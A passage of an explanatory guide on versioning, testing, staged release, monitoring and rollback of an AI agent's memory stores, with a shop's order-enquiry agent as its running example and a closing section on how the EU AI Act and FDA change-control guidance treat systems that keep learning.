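After a memory snapshot has passed its tests, customers will still send requests that the tests didn't include, and the websites and models the agent relies on can change without notice. So the shop has to keep checking its agent after release, and it needs a way to undo an update that turns out badly.

### What a version number has to record

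Suppose a customer complains on Thursday that the shop's agent told him on Tuesday that he had no order. The owner repeats his enquiry, and the agent finds the order immediately. Either the agent failed by chance on Tuesday, or it had a bad note that it has since lost. To find out which, the owner has to run Tuesday's agent on the enquiry several times, so she needs a record of everything that made up that agent:

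- the exact model version and its sampling settings
- the harness, including its instructions
- the tools, with their descriptions and permissions
- the memory snapshot
- the retrieval settings, such as how many notes the harness loads and which embedding model selects them

She also needs to know what the order system contained on Tuesday. If the order only appeared there on Wednesday, the agent was right.

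*AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells developers to keep versions of system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. The list leaves out memory, so two sessions with the same version number could read different notes. The parts also have to match. If the shop restores last month's notes but keeps this month's harness, the agent may read instructions to use a tool that no longer exists. A tianpan.co blog post, *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* (2026), borrows a sensible rule from data storage, which is to snapshot together anything that may have to be restored together.

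On Anthropic's platform, a session can use up to eight memory stores, so a version of the agent has to identify each of them. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the harness adds each store's name and description to the system prompt, so even renaming a store changes the text the model receives. The agent opens its notes with ordinary file tools, and the session's event log records each time it does so. The platform also saves a new version of a note at every change, which lets a developer reconstruct what the note said on a given day. But it may delete versions after 30 days, except for the recent versions of notes still in the store. If a complaint arrives after six weeks, the developer may be unable to reproduce the problem without having exported the history.

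### One update from start to finish

A careful weekend update of the shop's memory would have six steps:

1. Write the proposed memory to a copy.
2. Compare the two texts, looking for deleted notes and lost conditions, such as the word "web".
3. Run both snapshots on the regression and safety tests, and apply the acceptance rule.
4. Use the new memory in a few real sessions.
5. Compare those sessions with others that still use the old memory.
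6. Adopt the new memory everywhere, or go back to the old one.

Anthropic and Amazon support different parts of this.

| Step | Anthropic's documentation | Amazon's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Dreaming writes to a separate store | Recommends trying changes offline |
| Inspect | Developers can read both stores and the history of each note | Recommends a description of every change |
| Test | Describes no test of a new memory | Recommends tests and offers a service for them |
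| Release to a few | Possible, but not described | Recommends 5–10% of traffic at first, and offers a tool for it |
| Compare | Not described | Recommends separate metrics and a significance test |
| Restore | Possible, but without a single restore command | Recommends an automated process that takes under five minutes |

Amazon wrote its advice for prompts and other settings, and applying it to memory is an extension. Anthropic sells a grader called "outcomes" that checks an agent's work against a written list of criteria. A developer could use it in step 3, but would still have to run the agent with each of the two memories on the same tasks and compare the results. For step 4, the developer chooses which stores to attach when each session starts, so a short program could give the new store to one session in twenty. The two groups of sessions then need separate stores, or read-only access,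 because sessions that share a store also share whatever the agent writes to it.

A second page of guidance, AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, warns against letting agents change themselves while they are running, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad change reaches every user. An agent that writes notes during the day and reads them an hour later is changing itself in this way. The shop could follow the advice by making the main note store read-only and sending new notes to a second one, which later sessions would read only after the notes pass their tests.

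Releasing an update to a few customers limits the harm it can do, but a drop in quality then takes longer to detect. Suppose the shop gets 100 enquiries a day, its agent handles 80% of them correctly, and the new memory lowers that to 75%. If 5% of enquiries go to the new memory, the shop would need about 480 of them, or more than three months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An even split would take 17 days, but it would expose half the customers to the new memory and still not finish before next weekend's update.

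Large failures show up much sooner. If success on telephone orders falls from 90% to 30%, three or four of the first five such orders will typically fail, whereas the old memory would usually have failed on at most one. The new memory would receive one telephone order a day, so this takes about five days. A staged release is therefore useful for catching large failures that the tests missed. Smaller losses have to be caught in step 3, which tests both memories on the same enquiries.

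### When every customer has a different memory

Anthropic advises developers to use small memory stores with a clear purpose, such as one for each user and one for shared knowledge. A business with 10,000 customers that gives each customer a store has 10,000 different systems. Running 50 test enquiries on the old and new version of every store would take a million attempts per update.

The shared store needs the most thorough tests because a mistake there affects every customer. To check whether personal notes interfere with common skills, the shop can write one suite of enquiries that have the same correct answer for every customer, such as a request for a refund on a broken mug, and run it on copies of a sample of personal stores. To check personal knowledge, a program can compare facts in a customer's store with the shop's records, for example by asking the agent for her delivery address.

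If the shop tests 150 randomly chosen memory stores and finds no damage, the share of damaged stores is probably below 2%. That could still leave 200 customers with damaged stores, and the tests may have missed some damage in the sample. The shop should also test the largest, oldest and most heavily rewritten stores, but keep those results out of the estimate because those stores aren't typical.

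The consolidation procedure needs its own test. The shop can invent customers whose histories include awkward cases, such as a change of address or a preference that only applies to gifts, then consolidate each invented memory several times and check which facts and conditions remain. It should repeat this test whenever it changes the model that rewrites the memories, since in AgingBench a newer model lost far more facts than its predecessor. These tests estimate how often consolidation damages memories, but they can't show that a particular customer's memory is intact.

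Simple automatic checks can cover every memory store. A program could hold back an update if the text has shrunk by more than half, a current address has disappeared, or another customer's name has appeared. The length check would have caught the household agent's 50 notes collapsing into one.

Privacy limits how closely testers can inspect an agent's memory. What the agent stores about a customer may include her health, family or money, and she may not have agreed to let testers read it. Testing with invented customers avoids this problem. Automatic tests on real customers' memories reduce it if they report only a pass or a fail, but the test transcripts can repeat personal facts, so the shop should delete those too. Some businesses can't use a given service for such data at all. For example, Anthropic lists its hosted agents as not eligible for use under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

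Deletion requests also conflict with keeping old snapshots. Anthropic lets developers erase the text of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. They can't do this to a note's current version until they have replaced or deleted it. The shop also needs to erase the text from any snapshots it has exported, or a later rollback could bring back an address that a customer had asked it to delete.

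### What monitoring confuses with memory damage

The AWS guidance on adaptation recommends collecting feedback at three levels: whether each tool call worked, whether the agent completed the task, and whether the user got what he wanted. This feedback can reveal kinds of enquiry that nobody thought to test. It is less likely to reveal confident mistakes, because a customer who is wrongly told that he has no order may leave without reporting the problem. The shop can find some of these mistakes by checking a sample of answers against its order system.

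If a metric falls when a new version is released, the release may be the cause, but the timing doesn't prove it. AWS suggests matching the two dates and claims that this makes attribution "direct instead of inferred", but other things can change in the week of a memory update. A courier may redesign its tracking page, the holidays may bring more returns, or the model's provider may change the model under the same name. And if the agent writes notes all day, there is no single release to match.

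A small, fixed set of tasks helps separate these causes. For example, the shop could run the same 40 enquiries every night, once with a frozen old snapshot of the memory and once with a read-only copy of the current one.

| Cause of the problem | Success with real customers | Fixed tasks, old memory | Fixed tasks, current memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder requests | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Changed website or model | Falls | Falls | Falls |
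| Damaged memory | Falls | Steady | Falls |

The fixed tasks can reveal a changed website only if they use the real site and not a test copy. If results vary as much as in the shop's earlier tests, chance alone will move one night's score by about 4 points and a week's average by nearly 2. Causes can also combine, for example when a new model follows an old note more literally than the previous model did.

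The second safeguard is a comparison group, a randomly chosen tenth of customers whom the shop keeps on the old memory. These customers write in during the same holidays and deal with the same courier and model, so if success falls equally in both groups, the memory update is probably not responsible. It's better to assign customers than sessions, because someone who writes twice may otherwise get contradictory answers. If each customer has a separate memory store, the shop can randomly choose which stores to leave out of the consolidation.

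The comparison becomes less reliable as the old memory goes out of date. If the shop moves its returns warehouse, the old memory will give the wrong address, and the new one will look better even if its procedures have got worse. The group should therefore move to a newer snapshot from time to time, once that snapshot has performed well.

### What rollback can't restore

AWS advises developers to mark one version as known to be good and to roll back to it rather than to the most recent version, which may never have proved stable. It also recommends practising the rollback every three months.

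The quickest way to undo a dream is to attach the old store to new sessions. Sessions already running will keep using the new store, because Anthropic's platform doesn't let them switch partway through. The documentation suggests archiving or deleting the old store after switching to the new one, but doing so too early rules out this quick fix, since archiving is permanent and an archived store can't be attached to new sessions. If the agent has edited a single store in place, the developer has to restore the old text note by note, which calls for a script if the store is large.

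Restoring an agent's old notes doesn't reverse what it did while using a bad one. If a bad note led it to refund 30 customers who should have returned their goods first, the shop still has to find every session that used the note and decide what to do about each customer. Kargwal, in *Self-improving agents*, a post for a company that sells tools for testing agents, argues that memory updates need less evidence than changes to permissions or code because they are easier to inspect and undo. That is true of the text of the notes, but not of the refunds, emails or redirected parcels that result from them.

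The bad memory may also have left traces elsewhere. *The Rollback That Couldn't* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a faulty agent keeps writing to memory for as long as it runs. The shop's agent might have added "no orders" to a customer's record in another system. The transcripts from that week also remain, and if the next dream reads them, it may learn the same bad lesson. The shop should leave those sessions out of the dream or correct their outcomes first.

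Rollback can also discard useful lessons. Suppose that since the bad update, the agent has learned that a courier no longer delivers on Saturdays. Restoring last weekend's snapshot would delete that note too. The shop can restore the snapshot, collect the notes written since, drop any that depend on the faulty one, and test the rest as a new update. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log of changes identifies the agent and session that each note came from. This narrows the search for dependent notes, but the shop can't tell from a note's origin which older notes influenced it.

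### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An agent that answers questions about orders wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU amended the Act by a regulation of 8 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the same dates.

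Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that "continue to learn", it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

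Suppose a retailer's recruiting agent writes the note "Applicants with gaps in their CV rarely stay long." The note changes how the agent ranks applicants without changing the model's weights. There are good reasons to think the EU AI Act's rules on system changes still apply. Article 3(23) concerns changes to a system, which includes more than the model. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that follows new notes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, includes new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect a system's risks.

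But the recital also refers to changes in "the algorithm", and a provider could argue that notes are only data. The rules can reasonably be read to cover memory changes made without retraining, but this isn't clear, because neither article mentions stored notes.

The exception for learning systems raises a harder problem, because no provider can list in advance the notes an agent will write. A provider could instead document the procedure: what the agent may write notes about, which tests the notes must pass, and how much performance may change. CERRE interprets the exception to mean that changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where those limits lie.

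Many small updates could also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic checks for this, while keeping routine updates out of the assessment process. CERRE's paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the rules are.

Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, comes closest to addressing how memory goes wrong. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The recruiting agent could create this kind of feedback loop by rejecting applicants with gaps, never seeing one succeed, and taking that as proof that its note was right. The danger is the same whether the bias is in the weights or in a text file, though a provider could again argue that writing notes doesn't count as learning.

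In the United States, makers of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach.

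A plan could describe a weekly consolidation together with its tests and limits. It would be harder to cover notes that an agent writes freely, because the FDA's 2024 version asked for "specific, planned" modifications, and its outline of the testing method included retraining practices but not memory. Keeping separate memories for each hospital or patient need not be an obstacle in itself. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan states whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to all devices or only locally. The manufacturer would still have to show that its tests work for memories that don't yet exist.
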